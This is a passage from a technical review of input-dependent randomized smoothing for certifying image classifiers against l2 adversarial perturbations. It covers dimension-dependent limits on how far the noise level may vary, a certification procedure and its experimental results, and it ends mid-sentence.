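One experiment comes close to testing the deployed behaviour. Hong and Hong attacked ImageNet photographs before certification, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255, and then ran the whole procedure, including the generator, on the attacked images. Accuracy at radius 0 fell from 57% to 40%, compared with a fall from 44% to 30% for the method of Cohen and colleagues. The relative losses are almost equal, so the attack did not harm the input-dependent method disproportionately. But such a perturbation can have an l2 length of about 24, while the largest radius in their results is 3.5,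 so it can change a prediction without contradicting any certificate.

A fixed-noise certificate is still useful to someone who has the unperturbed input x. An auditor can fix the noise settings for a known image and prove that the resulting classifier gives the same answer throughout the region. The auditor can then rank known images by how stable f is around them, or compare two base classifiers on the same images. The auditor should set the offset μ(x) to zero, because otherwise the votes reflect how f behaves around x + μ(x), which may be far from x.

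A tester can also use the certificate to guide an attack on the deployed system. Inside the certified region, g_x always returns A, so if the deployed classifier returns anything else at some x′ there, its noise settings at x′ must differ from those at x. The tester can therefore concentrate on perturbations that change the noise generator's output.

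## How much can the noise differ between two nearby inputs?

The standard proof doesn't cover an attacked copy that gets a different noise level from the original, but another proof might. Súkeník and colleagues worked out exactly what p_A still guarantees when two inputs have different noise levels. How much the levels can differ depends on the number of pixels. In two dimensions they can differ a lot, but on CIFAR-10 a difference of 5% leaves no guarantee, even if f returns the same class on all 100,000 noisy copies.

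### The worst-case region becomes a ball

Let x₀ be the input to certify, with N pixel values and noise level σ₀. An attacker replaces x₀ with x₁ = x₀ + δ, which the deployed classifier smooths with noise level σ₁. There are two classes, A and B. As in the standard proof, the defender knows only that f returns A with probability p_A under the noise at x₀, and must bound how often f could return B under the noise at x₁.

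The Neyman-Pearson lemma holds for any pair of distributions, so the worst-case classifier still returns B at the points z with the largest likelihood ratio. The logarithm of that ratio is now

N log(σ₀/σ₁) + ‖z − x₀‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖²/(2σ₁²).

The ‖z‖² terms no longer cancel, so the boundary is a sphere instead of a hyperplane. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the ratio falls in every direction far from the two inputs, so B's region is a ball. Completing the square puts its centre at

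x₀ + δσ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²),

which is on the line through the two inputs, beyond x₁. If σ₁ is larger than σ₀, the noise at x₁ reaches farther out, and B's region is everything outside a ball. The centre of that ball is at x₀ − δσ₀²/(σ₁² − σ₀²), on the far side of x₀ from x₁.

As σ₁ approaches σ₀, these balls grow without limit, and the part of their surface near the inputs flattens into a hyperplane, giving the half-space of the standard proof. The ball's centre is about 10 times as far from x₀ as x₁ is when σ₁ = 0.95σ₀, and about 50 times as far when σ₁ = 0.99σ₀.

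No simple formula gives the probability that a Gaussian point lands in a ball, but statistical software can compute it. If the Gaussian has noise level σ, the squared distance from the point to the ball's centre, divided by σ², has a non-central chi-squared distribution. Its parameters are the number of dimensions N and the non-centrality, which is the squared distance from the Gaussian's mean to the centre, also divided by σ². If a is the length of δ, the non-centrality is σ₀²a²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)² for the noise at x₀ and σ₁²a²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)² for the noise at x₁.

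This leads to a test for a single pair of inputs:

1. Choose the ball's radius so that B has probability exactly 1 − p_A under the noise at x₀.
2. Compute the probability of the same region under the noise at x₁.

Súkeník and colleagues call the result ξ(a) and define it separately for σ₁ < σ₀ and σ₁ > σ₀. If ξ(a) is below one half, every f with the observed p_A makes the deployed classifier return A at x₁. If ξ(a) is above one half, at least one such f makes the classifier return B, so knowing p_A and the two noise levels is not enough to certify x₁.

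### Why 5% matters in 3,072 dimensions

The effect of dimension is easiest to see when x₁ is so close to x₀ that δ is practically zero. If σ₁ < σ₀, the ball is then centred on x₀. Suppose p_A = 0.99 and σ₁ = 0.95σ₀.

In two dimensions, noise with level σ stays within distance R of its centre with probability 1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²)). The worst-case classifier uses the R that makes this probability 0.01 at σ₀. At 0.95σ₀ the exponent is 1/0.95² ≈ 1.108 times as large, so the probability of B rises from 1% to 1.1%, which is a harmless increase.

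For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the same two steps raise the probability of B from 1% to about 95%. The prediction therefore changes to B, even though the image is almost the same and the noise is only 5% weaker.

A small change in noise level matters in high dimensions because nearly all noise vectors there have almost the same length. The squared length divided by σ² has mean N and standard deviation √(2N), so its relative spread shrinks as N grows. Measured in units of σ₀, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at level σ₀ lie 55.4 ± 0.7 from x₀. The closest 1% lie within 53.8, and the worst-case classifier returns B on that ball. At 0.95σ₀ the copies lie about 52.7 ± 0.7 from x₀, so nearly all of them are inside the ball. In two dimensions the distance is 1.25 ± 0.66, and shrinking it by 5% moves few copies across any boundary.

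Such a classifier's output depends only on how noisy the picture is, not on what it shows. An image with N pixel values contains N independent draws of the noise, so the classifier can estimate the noise level with a relative error of about 1/√(2N). The error is 50% in two dimensions, 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.16% on ImageNet. Súkeník and colleagues make the same comparison with a statistical test of whether two noise levels are equal, which distinguishes them more reliably with more data.

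### The limit on the ratio

Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a general limit, which they call the curse of dimensionality. If σ₁ < σ₀ and

log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 log(1 − p_A)/N,

then p_A cannot certify x₁, however close it is to x₀. Both sides are negative. The left side is zero when the two levels are equal and falls as they move apart, while the right side approaches zero as N grows. For σ₁ > σ₀ the same inequality applies with σ₁²/σ₀² multiplied by (N − 1)/N throughout.

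The proof for σ₁ < σ₀ considers only δ = 0. Let t be the value that a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − p_A. The squared radius of the ball is tσ₀², or t(σ₀²/σ₁²) in units of σ₁². The median of the chi-squared distribution is less than N, so B wins at x₁ if t(σ₀²/σ₁²) is at least N. A Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for the tails of a distribution, shows that t(σ₀²/σ₁²) reaches N whenever the inequality holds.

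A weaker version is easier to read. If

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p_A)/N)),

then p_A cannot certify x₁. For large N the right side is close to 1 − √(−log(1 − p_A)/N), so the permitted drop shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that the theorem permits. MNIST is a dataset of 28 × 28 grayscale images of handwritten digits. The last column uses the chi-squared distribution directly, without the Chernoff bound.

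| Dataset | N | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 | p_A = 0.999, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.995 |

At p_A = 0.999 on CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that the noise level σ₁ at x₁ must be between 0.953 and 1.048 times the level σ₀ at x₀, so increases are about as restricted as decreases.

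The real restriction is noticeably stronger than these bounds suggest, although Súkeník and colleagues describe them as very tight. On CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.999, the theorem permits a drop of 4.7%, while the direct calculation permits 3.9%. With p_A = 0.9, the figures are 2.7% and 1.6%. The two thresholds look alike in a plot against N because both approach 1, but the permitted drops shrink at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant in high dimensions.

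A larger p_A helps very little, because it enters through a logarithm. The last value of p_A in the main part of the table, 0.99993, is the highest that 100,000 samples can establish. To allow σ to drop by 10% on CIFAR-10, 1 − p_A would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ noisy copies to establish by sampling. To allow σ to halve, 1 − p_A would have to be below about 10⁻⁴²⁴.

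With many classes, a defender can estimate the runner-up's probability p_B separately instead of using the pessimistic 1 − p_A, but the limit remains. Súkeník and colleagues state the theorem with p_B in place of 1 − p_A in their conference slides, and the thresholds depend on p_B in the same way. A smaller p_B widens the margin slightly, but nothing makes p_B shrink as images get larger.

### The limit tightens with distance

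Staying above the threshold is necessary for a certificate but not sufficient, because the theorem only covers the value of ξ at distance zero, and ξ never decreases as x₁ moves away. When σ₁ < σ₀, this is because the ball's centre lies beyond x₁. Moving x₁ a little farther out brings it closer to the centre and makes the old ball more likely, so the worst-case ball for the new position is at least as bad as the old one.

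For images there is a simple approximation to ξ, which the paper doesn't give. The worst-case classifier can tell the noise at x₁ from the noise at x₀ in two ways. It can look at the position along δ, which has shifted by ‖δ‖/σ₀ standard deviations. It can also look at the length of the noise, which has shifted by √(2N)·|1 − σ₁/σ₀| standard deviations. In high dimensions these two measurements are almost independent, so the shifts combine like the sides of a right triangle. When the two noise levels are close, x₁ can be certified if approximately

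(‖δ‖/σ₀)² + 2N(1 − σ₁/σ₀)² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

When the noise levels are equal, this condition reduces to that of Cohen and colleagues. Setting δ = 0 gives the thresholds in the table's last column to within about 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, which gives a fixed-noise certificate of 1.55. The smallest allowed ratio of σ₁ to σ₀ is 0.961 at distance 0, 0.963 at 0.5, 0.970 at 1.0 and 0.991 at 1.5. At 1.55 the distance alone uses up the whole allowance, so the two noise levels must be equal. To certify a radius of 1.0, the defender therefore has to show that no image within that distance gets a noise level below about 0.485. The theorem's threshold would have allowed noise levels down to 0.477.

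The approximation also suggests that using different noise at x₁ can only reduce the certified radius. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, for given σ₀ and p_A, no noise function can yield a larger radius than the fixed-noise certificate. Their proof uses the half-space that is the worst case for constant noise. This half-space still fits the observed p_A at x₀, because σ₀ hasn't changed. A half-space has probability above one half under any Gaussian whose mean lies inside it, whatever the noise level. So if x₁ is beyond the fixed-noise radius, this half-space makes the deployed classifier return B there for every possible σ₁.

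Input-dependent smoothing can therefore gain only by choosing a better σ₀ for each input, and any variation of σ inside the ball then reduces the radius that p_A can certify. The preprints that searched for the best σ at each test image reported the largest radii that any proof from p_A could have given them, and those radii would have required σ to be constant within the ball.

### How fast the noise may change

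A limit on pairs of inputs becomes a limit on the noise function once the distance between them is fixed. Súkeník and colleagues measure the speed of change by the semi-elasticity r, a number such that

|log σ(x) − log σ(y)| ≤ r‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. Over a distance R, the noise level can fall at most by a factor of exp(−rR). If it may fall that far, the theorem permits a certified radius of R only when, for large N,

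r ≤ (1/R)√(−log(1 − p_A)/N).

For R = 1 and p_A = 0.999, r can be at most 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet.

Even these small values of r let the noise level vary considerably between images, because images are far apart compared with certified radii. Two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values differ by 0.25 everywhere are 13.9 apart, so with r = 0.048 their noise levels can differ by a factor of 1.95. Two ImageNet photographs with the same pixel difference are 111 apart, and with r = 0.006 their noise levels can differ by the same factor. As long as the target radius stays the same, r falls as 1/√N while the distance between images grows as √N, so increasing N doesn't reduce how much the noise can vary between typical inputs.

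Súkeník and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they let the target radius grow too. Consider the same picture at a higher resolution. If each pixel is replaced by an 8 × 8 block of identical pixels, every distance grows by a factor of 8, including the length of a perturbation that looks the same to a viewer. The distance to the decision boundary grows similarly, and σ has to grow with it because sampling caps the certified radius at a fixed multiple of σ. In their calculation the target radius is c√N, and two typical inputs are C√N apart, where c and C are constants. Substituting the radius into the bound on r gives

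r ≤ √(−log(1 − p_A))/(cN),

so r falls as 1/N. The relative difference between the noise levels of two typical inputs is then at most about

(C/c)√(−log(1 − p_A)/N),

which falls as 1/√N. (The paper prints C inside the root, but it belongs outside.) In the example, enlarging CIFAR-10 images to the size of ImageNet photographs raises the target radius from 1 to 8 and lowers the largest r to 0.00075. Two images that could differ by a factor of 1.95 in their noise levels can then differ by only about 9%.

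The scaling that applies depends on the attack. If the attacker may change each pixel by a given amount, the radius has to grow with the image size, and input-dependent noise can hardly vary at high resolution. Published experiments mostly keep the radius fixed and use much the same noise levels on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. At those settings the restriction on r is severe, but the range of noise levels across the dataset need not shrink.

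These bounds on r are again only necessary conditions. Putting ‖δ‖ = R and |1 − σ₁/σ₀| = rR into the triangle approximation gives the radius that a semi-elastic noise function actually allows:

R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(1 + 2Nr²σ₀²).

The numerator is the fixed-noise certificate, and the square root reduces it to account for the varying σ. The reduction is small only if r is well below 1/(σ₀√(2N)). On CIFAR-10 with σ₀ = 0.5, that value is 0.026, and a noise function with r = 0.026 loses about 30% of the radius. The same r removes a larger share of the radius at high noise levels, where a defender most wants a larger radius. Súkeník and colleagues use the exact ξ functions, not this approximation, in their certification algorithm for slowly varying noise.

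### Other proofs and other kinds of noise

The limit could have been a quirk of the worst-case ball or of Gaussian noise, but two further results suggest that it is neither.

Súkeník and colleagues also generalised the older certificate of Li and colleagues, which uses the Rényi divergence. This is a measure of how different two distributions are, with an adjustable order α. Running f on noisy copies cannot increase the divergence between the noise at x₀ and the noise at x₁. If that divergence is small enough, the most likely class must be the same at both inputs. For two Gaussians it equals

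α‖δ‖²/(2s²) + (N/(1 − α)) log(s/(σ₁^(1−α) σ₀^α)), where s² = (1 − α)σ₁² + ασ₀².

The first term grows with the distance between the inputs and doesn't involve N. The second is zero if the noise levels are equal. Otherwise it is positive and proportional to N, even when x₁ = x₀. The maximum divergence the certificate allows depends on p_A, p_B and α, but not on N, so if the noise levels differ, the second term alone exceeds it when N is large enough.

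Súkeník and colleagues plot the resulting radius for p_A = 0.99 and σ₁ = 0.8σ₀. The older method's formula gives a positive radius only up to about 47 dimensions. The worst-case ball, which gives the exact answer, allows one up to 63 dimensions and fails beyond that for the same reason.

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) proves a related theorem for noise that need not be Gaussian. The noise values of different pixels must be independent and identically distributed, with mean zero, variance one and a finite fourth moment. Two inputs at most ½ apart get this noise multiplied by different constants, σ and τ. If f returns some class at the first input with probability p, where p is between ½ and 1, then in the worst case it returns that class at the second input with probability at most C/N. C depends on p, σ, τ, the allowed distance and the fourth moment, but not on N. The paper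 proposes a way to train f for use with fixed noise, and uses the theorem to argue that better training is more promising than input-dependent noise.

The proof again uses a classifier that depends only on how noisy the image is. It returns the original class when the average squared noise per pixel is within a narrow band around σ². By the law of large numbers, this average converges to σ² at the first input and to τ² at the second. As N grows, the band can get narrower, and almost every noisy copy of the second input falls outside it. The argument works for any noise whose average square converges in the same way, so replacing Gaussian noise with another common distribution doesn't avoid the problem.

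The wider scope comes at the cost of precision. C contains the term

4σ⁴(m − 1)/((τ² − σ²)²(1 − p)),

where m is the fourth moment, and this term explodes as τ approaches σ. With Gaussian noise, p = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.475, C is about 84,000. On CIFAR-10 the bound C/N is then far above 1 and doesn't restrict anything. It falls below one half only above about 168,000 dimensions, so it bites on ImageNet. The exact Gaussian calculation already rules out the same pair of noise levels on CIFAR-10. The printed proof also has σ² + τ² in several places where it needs the difference of the two squares, but correcting this changes only C.

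Jeong and colleagues conclude that the noise must be almost constant throughout the region being certified. This is correct for certificates that rely on the worst-case classifier.

### What else a defender can know

The theorems of Súkeník and colleagues limit only what can be inferred from p_A at a single noise level, and a defender can measure more than that. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a review of the field, summarises the result too broadly, as showing that input-dependent smoothing suffers from the curse of dimensionality in general.

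The worst-case classifier also behaves unlike a typical trained network. It classifies the image correctly at σ₀ but incorrectly when the noise is 5% weaker, whereas real classifiers usually do better with less noise. It is built for one pair of inputs, independently of the deployed network, so it doesn't help an attacker.

Real networks usually behave well, but that isn't a proof. The defender can get a guarantee by running f on copies of x₀ with noise level σ₁ as well as σ₀. At x₁ the deployed classifier gives the same answer as the fixed-noise classifier with σ₁, which the standard theorem covers. If f returns A with probability p₁ on copies of x₀ with noise level σ₁, the deployed classifier therefore returns A at x₁ whenever ‖δ‖ is below σ₁Φ⁻¹(p₁). The dimension doesn't appear in this bound, which holds however far σ₁ is from σ₀.

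If a noise function takes only a few values, the defender can compute the standard radius at x₀ for each value that might occur nearby, check that the class is A every time, and report the smallest radius. In the earlier example on the line, f returns B between 0.4 and 0.6, and the noise levels are 1 at 0 and 0.05 at 0.5. If those are the only two values, the standard radii at 0, computed with exact probabilities, are 1.47 for σ = 1 and 0.40 for σ = 0.05. The radius of 0.40 is sound, and the defender can't improve it without knowing where each noise level applies, because the classifier with σ = 0.05 switches to B just past 0.4.

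Each noise level needs its own samples, and the failure probability α has to be divided among the levels. The sampling ceiling also applies to each level separately, so with 100,000 samples the reported radius can't exceed about 3.8 times the smallest noise level that might occur in the ball. At σ = 0.05 that is 0.19. Giving an input a large σ therefore doesn't raise its ceiling if any neighbour in the ball might use a small σ.

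Locally constant noise avoids the limit. If σ₁ = σ₀ throughout the certified ball, the calculation does not depend on N, and noise levels outside the ball can differ by any amount.

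## How is a slowly varying noise level certified, and what does it gain?

If σ changes inside the ball around x₀, a certificate must cover every noise level that an attacker could reach there. The ξ functions of Súkeník and colleagues handle a single pair of inputs whose noise levels are known. Although the ball contains infinitely many inputs, two checks at each distance are enough.

### From a pair of inputs to a ball

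Suppose x₁ lies at distance R from x₀ and its noise level σ₁ is lower than σ₀, the level at x₀. Lowering σ₁ further makes the noise at the two points easier to tell apart, which helps the worst-case classifier. Súkeník and colleagues prove that if p_A is too low to certify x₁ at some noise level below σ₀, it is also too low at every smaller level. Above σ₀, the same holds for higher levels. So if the lowest and highest noise levels at distance R both pass the test, every level between them passes too.

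Finding those two levels exactly would mean searching a sphere in 3,072 dimensions. The semi-elasticity r gives bounds without a search, because at distance R the noise level must lie between σ₀exp(−rR) and σ₀exp(rR). The certified radius is then the largest R that satisfies both

ξ_>(R, σ₀exp(−rR)) < ½ and ξ_<(R, σ₀exp(rR)) < ½,

where the second argument is the noise level at x₁. ξ_> is the version for σ₁ < σ₀ and ξ_< the version for σ₁ > σ₀. A radius R that passes also covers all smaller distances, since both the range of noise levels and the shift of the input are smaller there.

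The bounds assume that the noise function increases and decreases as fast as it is allowed to from every input. A real noise function rarely does, so the certified radius is usually smaller than it could be. But the certificate applies to a fixed f and a fixed σ(x), so the system doesn't have to remember past inputs.

### The search, and why it stops short of ImageNet

The procedure for one input runs as follows:

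1. Compute σ₀ = σ(x₀), run f on noisy copies at that level and obtain the usual lower bound on p_A. Abstain if it is ½ or less.
2. Lay out a fine grid of candidate radii and start with the smallest.
3. For the candidate R, compute the two extreme noise levels σ₀exp(−rR) and σ₀exp(rR).
4. Evaluate ξ_> at the lower level and ξ_< at the higher one.
5. If both are below ½, move on to the next candidate. Otherwise stop and return the last candidate that passed.

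The printed pseudocode returns the candidate that failed, which is one grid step too far. This matters little on a fine grid, but an implementation should avoid it. To save time, the actual search tests only the grid points at square positions (the 1st, 4th, 9th and so on) until one fails, then tests the points in the last gap.

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5, p_A = 0.999 and r = 0.01, the two noise levels to check at R = 1 are 0.495 and 0.505, and both pass. By the triangle approximation from the previous section, the search ends near R = 1.44, compared with R = 1.55 for constant noise.

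The method adds little computation time. On the machine Súkeník and colleagues used, the standard procedure took about 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and theirs took 15 to 20. Numerical precision is a harder problem. The ξ functions divide by (σ₀² − σ₁²)², which is tiny because the design keeps the two noise levels nearly equal. For small R, the non-centrality parameter is about 1/(4r²σ₀²), or 174,000 for σ₀ = 0.12 and r = 0.01. The software for the non-central chi-squared distribution becomes unstable with inputs this large.

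Their workaround again uses the monotonicity theorem, which implies that overestimating how far σ₁ can be from σ₀ only shrinks the certificate. The search may therefore replace a level that is too close to σ₀ with a more distant one. On CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.999, when σ₁ is below σ₀, the search never tests a value above 0.9963σ₀. By the triangle approximation, this reduces the radius by less than 1%. But the safe threshold depends on p_A and on the dimension. Súkeník and colleagues set it by plotting the ξ functions and checking by eye whether the curves look correct, so the soundness of a computed radius also depends on this check.

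They found no workaround for ImageNet and call certification there an open challenge. An ImageNet image has 64 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so keeping the percentage loss of radius the same requires an r 8 times smaller. That makes the non-centrality 64 times larger, about 11 million in the example above.

### A noise function built from nearest neighbours

The procedure works for any noise function with a known r. A useful one should also give large σ to inputs far from the decision boundary of f and small σ to inputs near it. Súkeník and colleagues chose

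σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(d(x) − m)),

where d(x) is the mean distance from x to its k nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level and m is a constant. They reason that an isolated input probably lies far from the boundary. Dense clusters of training images pull strongly on the network's weights during training, so the boundary tends to follow their shape closely.

This function is r-semi-elastic by the triangle inequality. For any inputs x and y, each of the k training images nearest to y is at most ‖x − y‖ farther from x than from y, so their mean distance from x is at most d(y) + ‖x − y‖. The k images nearest to x may be different, but their mean distance from x can't be larger. Hence d(x) ≤ d(y) + ‖x − y‖, and swapping x and y gives the reverse bound. Since log σ(x) − log σ(y) = r(d(x) − d(y)), the logarithms differ by at most r‖x − y‖.

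The argument holds only if σ is computed from the true nearest neighbours. Large systems often use a fast approximate search, which may return different neighbours for two almost identical inputs, and σ could then jump. The system also has to keep the training set available at prediction time.

For CIFAR-10, Súkeník and colleagues used k = 20 and m = 5, which makes the smallest noise levels in the test set about σ_b. With r = 0.01, an image at a mean distance of 10 from its neighbours gets exp(0.05) times σ_b, an increase of about 5%, which is also typical across the test set. Doubling the noise would require a mean distance of 74, but CIFAR-10 images can be at most 55.4 apart.

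At r = 0.01, two images 13.9 apart could have noise levels that differ by 15%. But this function often gives such images nearly the same σ, because their mean distances to their own neighbours are often similar.

### What it gained on images

Súkeník and colleagues compared the noise function σ(x) with a constant noise level, σ = σ_b, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They set σ_b to 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50, and r to 0.01 and 0.02. They trained f on images with constant noise, at a level equal either to σ_b or to the average σ(x) over the test set.

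At the two smaller noise levels, varying the noise improved certified accuracy at large radii. The accuracy waterfall became less abrupt, since images with a larger σ have a larger maximum certifiable radius. At a noise level of 0.50, the results were generally worse than with constant noise.

The varying noise did not help with two other complaints about constant noise, that it lowers accuracy and that it hurts some classes much more than others. The table gives CIFAR-10 averages over eight training runs at r = 0.01. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs, and the class spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten classes.

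| | σ_b = 0.12 | σ_b = 0.25 | σ_b = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%), constant σ | 85.1 ± 0.6 | 79.2 ± 0.4 | 67.4 ± 1.8 |
| Accuracy (%), varying σ | 85.2 ± 0.2 | 78.0 ± 1.3 | 67.3 ± 0.8 |
| Class spread (points), constant σ | 7.6 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Class spread (points), varying σ | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.0 |

Súkeník and colleagues consider none of the accuracy differences significant. That judgment is slightly too lenient for the 1.2-point drop at 0.25, which is about 2.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 98.8% everywhere and changed by at most 0.05 points.

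The comparison also favors the varying noise. Because σ(x) starts at about σ_b and goes up, the average image gets more noise than in the constant scheme, and more noise alone raises the ceiling. An ablation in the appendix removes this advantage by raising the constant to the average of σ(x), which is 0.126, 0.263 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10. The varying noise then no longer had better certified accuracy, even at σ_b = 0.12, where it had done best. Setting one constant about 5% higher would therefore have given the same improvement.

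The ablation plots use a single trained network per setting, so they might not show a small effect. In a separate test, accuracy at 0.50 varied between training runs with a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. In the main text, Súkeník and colleagues maintain that the varying noise still has a milder waterfall than the raised constant. This must be partly true, since an image with above-average σ can have a radius beyond the constant's ceiling, but it affects few images when the noise levels differ by a few percent.

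Input-dependent noise during training looks more promising for the balance between classes. The certificate holds for any f, so r can be larger in training than at test time without affecting soundness. Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with the same formula at rates of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.1 and certified all of them with r = 0.01. At σ_b = 0.25, a training rate of 0.04 reduced the class spread from 10.7 to 8.1 points. It also raised certified accuracy at large radii, with some loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. A rate of 0.1 was too high, and at σ_b = 0.50 the spread rose from 15.3 to 23.0 points. Here too the average noise increases with the rate, by roughly 20% at 0.04, so these figures don't separate the effect of varying the noise from that of adding more.

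### Why the base noise level matters

Súkeník and colleagues attribute the dependence on σ_b to the size of the ball. At σ = 0.12, no image can have a radius above about 0.46, and over that distance a function with r = 0.01 changes by less than half a percent. At σ = 0.50, the largest radius is about 1.9, and the noise level can change by almost 2% over that distance.

The next table uses the triangle approximation to quantify this for a CIFAR-10 image at the typical mean distance of 10 when f returns the same class on all 100,000 noisy copies. The entries are the largest radii that such an image can get.

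| Noise function | σ_b = 0.12 | σ_b = 0.25 | σ_b = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, σ_b | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| Varying, r = 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Varying, r = 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.59 |
| Constant, 5% above σ_b | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Varying the noise increases the radius by giving the image more noise (5% more at r = 0.01, 10% more at r = 0.02), but reduces it because the certificate must allow for σ changing inside the ball. At 0.12 the reduction is negligible. At 0.50 it exceeds the increase, and doubling r makes the reduction about three times as large. The raised constant in the last row provides the extra noise without the reduction, so it matches or beats the varying noise at r = 0.01 in every column.

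Varying the noise can outperform constant noise only if the extra noise goes to images that the classifier still labels correctly with it. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance to neighbours evidently doesn't identify those images well enough to make up for the loss.

### Data that fits the noise function

To test the noise function on data that suit it, Súkeník and colleagues built synthetic datasets in 2 to 400 dimensions. One class fills a narrow cone with its tip at the origin, and the other surrounds the cone. Both classes are densest near the origin, so isolated points lie far from the boundary, as the noise function assumes. The region classified as the cone also shrinks quickly under strong smoothing, so strong constant noise reduces accuracy.

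| Dimensions | Constant σ | Accuracy (%) | σ_b | r | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 94.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 96.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 94.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 96.3 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 88.6 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 83.0 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 85.0 |
| 180 | 2.0 | 71.3 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 72.6 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 62.3 | 1.95 | 0.005 | 62.3 |

Súkeník and colleagues report that in these settings varying the noise improved both the accuracy and the certified radii. When they set σ_b equal to the constant noise level, in 2 and in 60 dimensions, accuracy stayed exactly the same and the radii still grew. So the sound procedure can beat constant noise, though they concede that the example is "designed in our favour".

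The noise varied far more here than on CIFAR-10. Some points were so isolated that Súkeník and colleagues capped σ(x) at 5σ_b to avoid numerical problems. Even so, the accuracy advantage had disappeared by 400 dimensions, far fewer than CIFAR-10's 3,072. At 400 dimensions, r had to be 40 times smaller than in two dimensions.

They suspect that the function fails on images because the distance between two pictures is a poor measure of how different their contents are. A shifted copy of a photograph can be farther from the original than a photograph of something else. They propose finding a distance that better reflects the geometry of images and of convolutional networks. Any replacement would still need a proven bound on how fast σ changes with l2 distance, because the attacker's perturbation is measured in l2.

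### Moving the mean of the noise

A defender can also let the mean of the noise depend on the input without changing its spread. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, start from a proof that averaging linear scores over zero-mean noise can't move a flat boundary, even if the amount of noise varies with the input. Only noise with a non-zero mean can move such a boundary to a better place.

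Their method handles two classes, +1 and −1. The base classifier computes a score g(x), and the sign of the score is the class. Noise whose mean has length α can raise or lower a linear score by at most α times the length of its gradient. Ideally the shift would favour the true class. Since the system doesn't know the true class, it uses the label ŷ(x) of the nearest stored training point, and the new score is

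g(x) + αŷ(x)‖∇g(x)‖.

For non-linear g, Anderson and Sojoudi use the same formula, which treats g as linear near x. The formula contains no random noise, so prediction and certification need no sampling. As α grows, the classifier becomes a plain nearest-neighbour classifier.

The certificate requires the gradient of g to be L-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most L times the distance moved. The certified radius is the smaller of two distances.

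- The first is the distance within which the new score can't change sign as long as ŷ stays the same. If s is the absolute value of the new score at x, it is the positive solution t of (αL + ‖∇g(x)‖)t + Lt² = s.
- The second is the distance within which ŷ can't change. For each stored point with the opposite label, it takes the distance from x to the plane halfway between that point and the nearest neighbour of x, and keeps the smallest.

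An invented example on the line illustrates both. Let g(x) = x, so the original boundary is at 0, and store two training points, −2 with label −1 and 4 with label +1. The nearest label changes at 1, halfway between them. With α = 0.5 the boundary moves from 0 to 0.5, and with α of 1 or more it moves to 1. For the input 2 and α = 0.5, the first distance is 2.5 and the second is 1, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two, 1. The true distance to the boundary at 0.5 is 1.5.

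The certificate for Hong and colleagues' learned offset has no counterpart to the second distance. The input-dependent mean is sound here because the system can prove that its direction is locally constant.

The experiments with certified radii are small. On two-dimensional spiral data with a linear base classifier, the average certified radius and the accuracy both increased with α. For MNIST, Anderson and Sojoudi trained a convolutional network to separate eights from other digits and stored ten training images. Under attacks with perturbations of length 0.5 and 1, their method kept its accuracy as α increased, while the accuracy of Gaussian smoothing fell towards chance as σ increased. In a further test with perturbations of length up to 3, their method with α = 10 stayed accurate at greater lengths than Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.05.

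These results cover particular attacks and are not certificates, and Anderson and Sojoudi point out that the attacks targeted the base network instead of the modified classifier. The radius formula doesn't apply to that network because it uses rectified linear units, whose gradient jumps, so no finite L exists. A network with smooth activations would have a finite L, but the radius would depend on its size. However large α is, the first distance can't exceed roughly ‖∇g(x)‖/L, so a network whose gradient changes quickly gets a small certified radius.

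### Letting a network choose the noise

*Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks* (Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson, 2025) calls the known conditions for rigorous input-dependent smoothing "restrictive" and describes certifying practically useful radii as an open challenge. It criticises both nearest-neighbour methods for having to store data and for tying the noise to one particular formula. Its own scheme uses a small neural network to compute σ(x). Normalising the network's weights keeps its slope below a chosen limit ℓ, and its last layer keeps σ(x) above a minimum σ_min.

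They extend the second proof of the standard certificate, the one that bounds the slope of Φ⁻¹(p). When the input moves, p changes because the centre of the noise moves and because its spread changes. The worst case for the first change is a half-space, as before. For the second it is a classifier that depends only on the length of the noise. Adding the two bounds, they prove that Φ⁻¹(p) has a slope of at most

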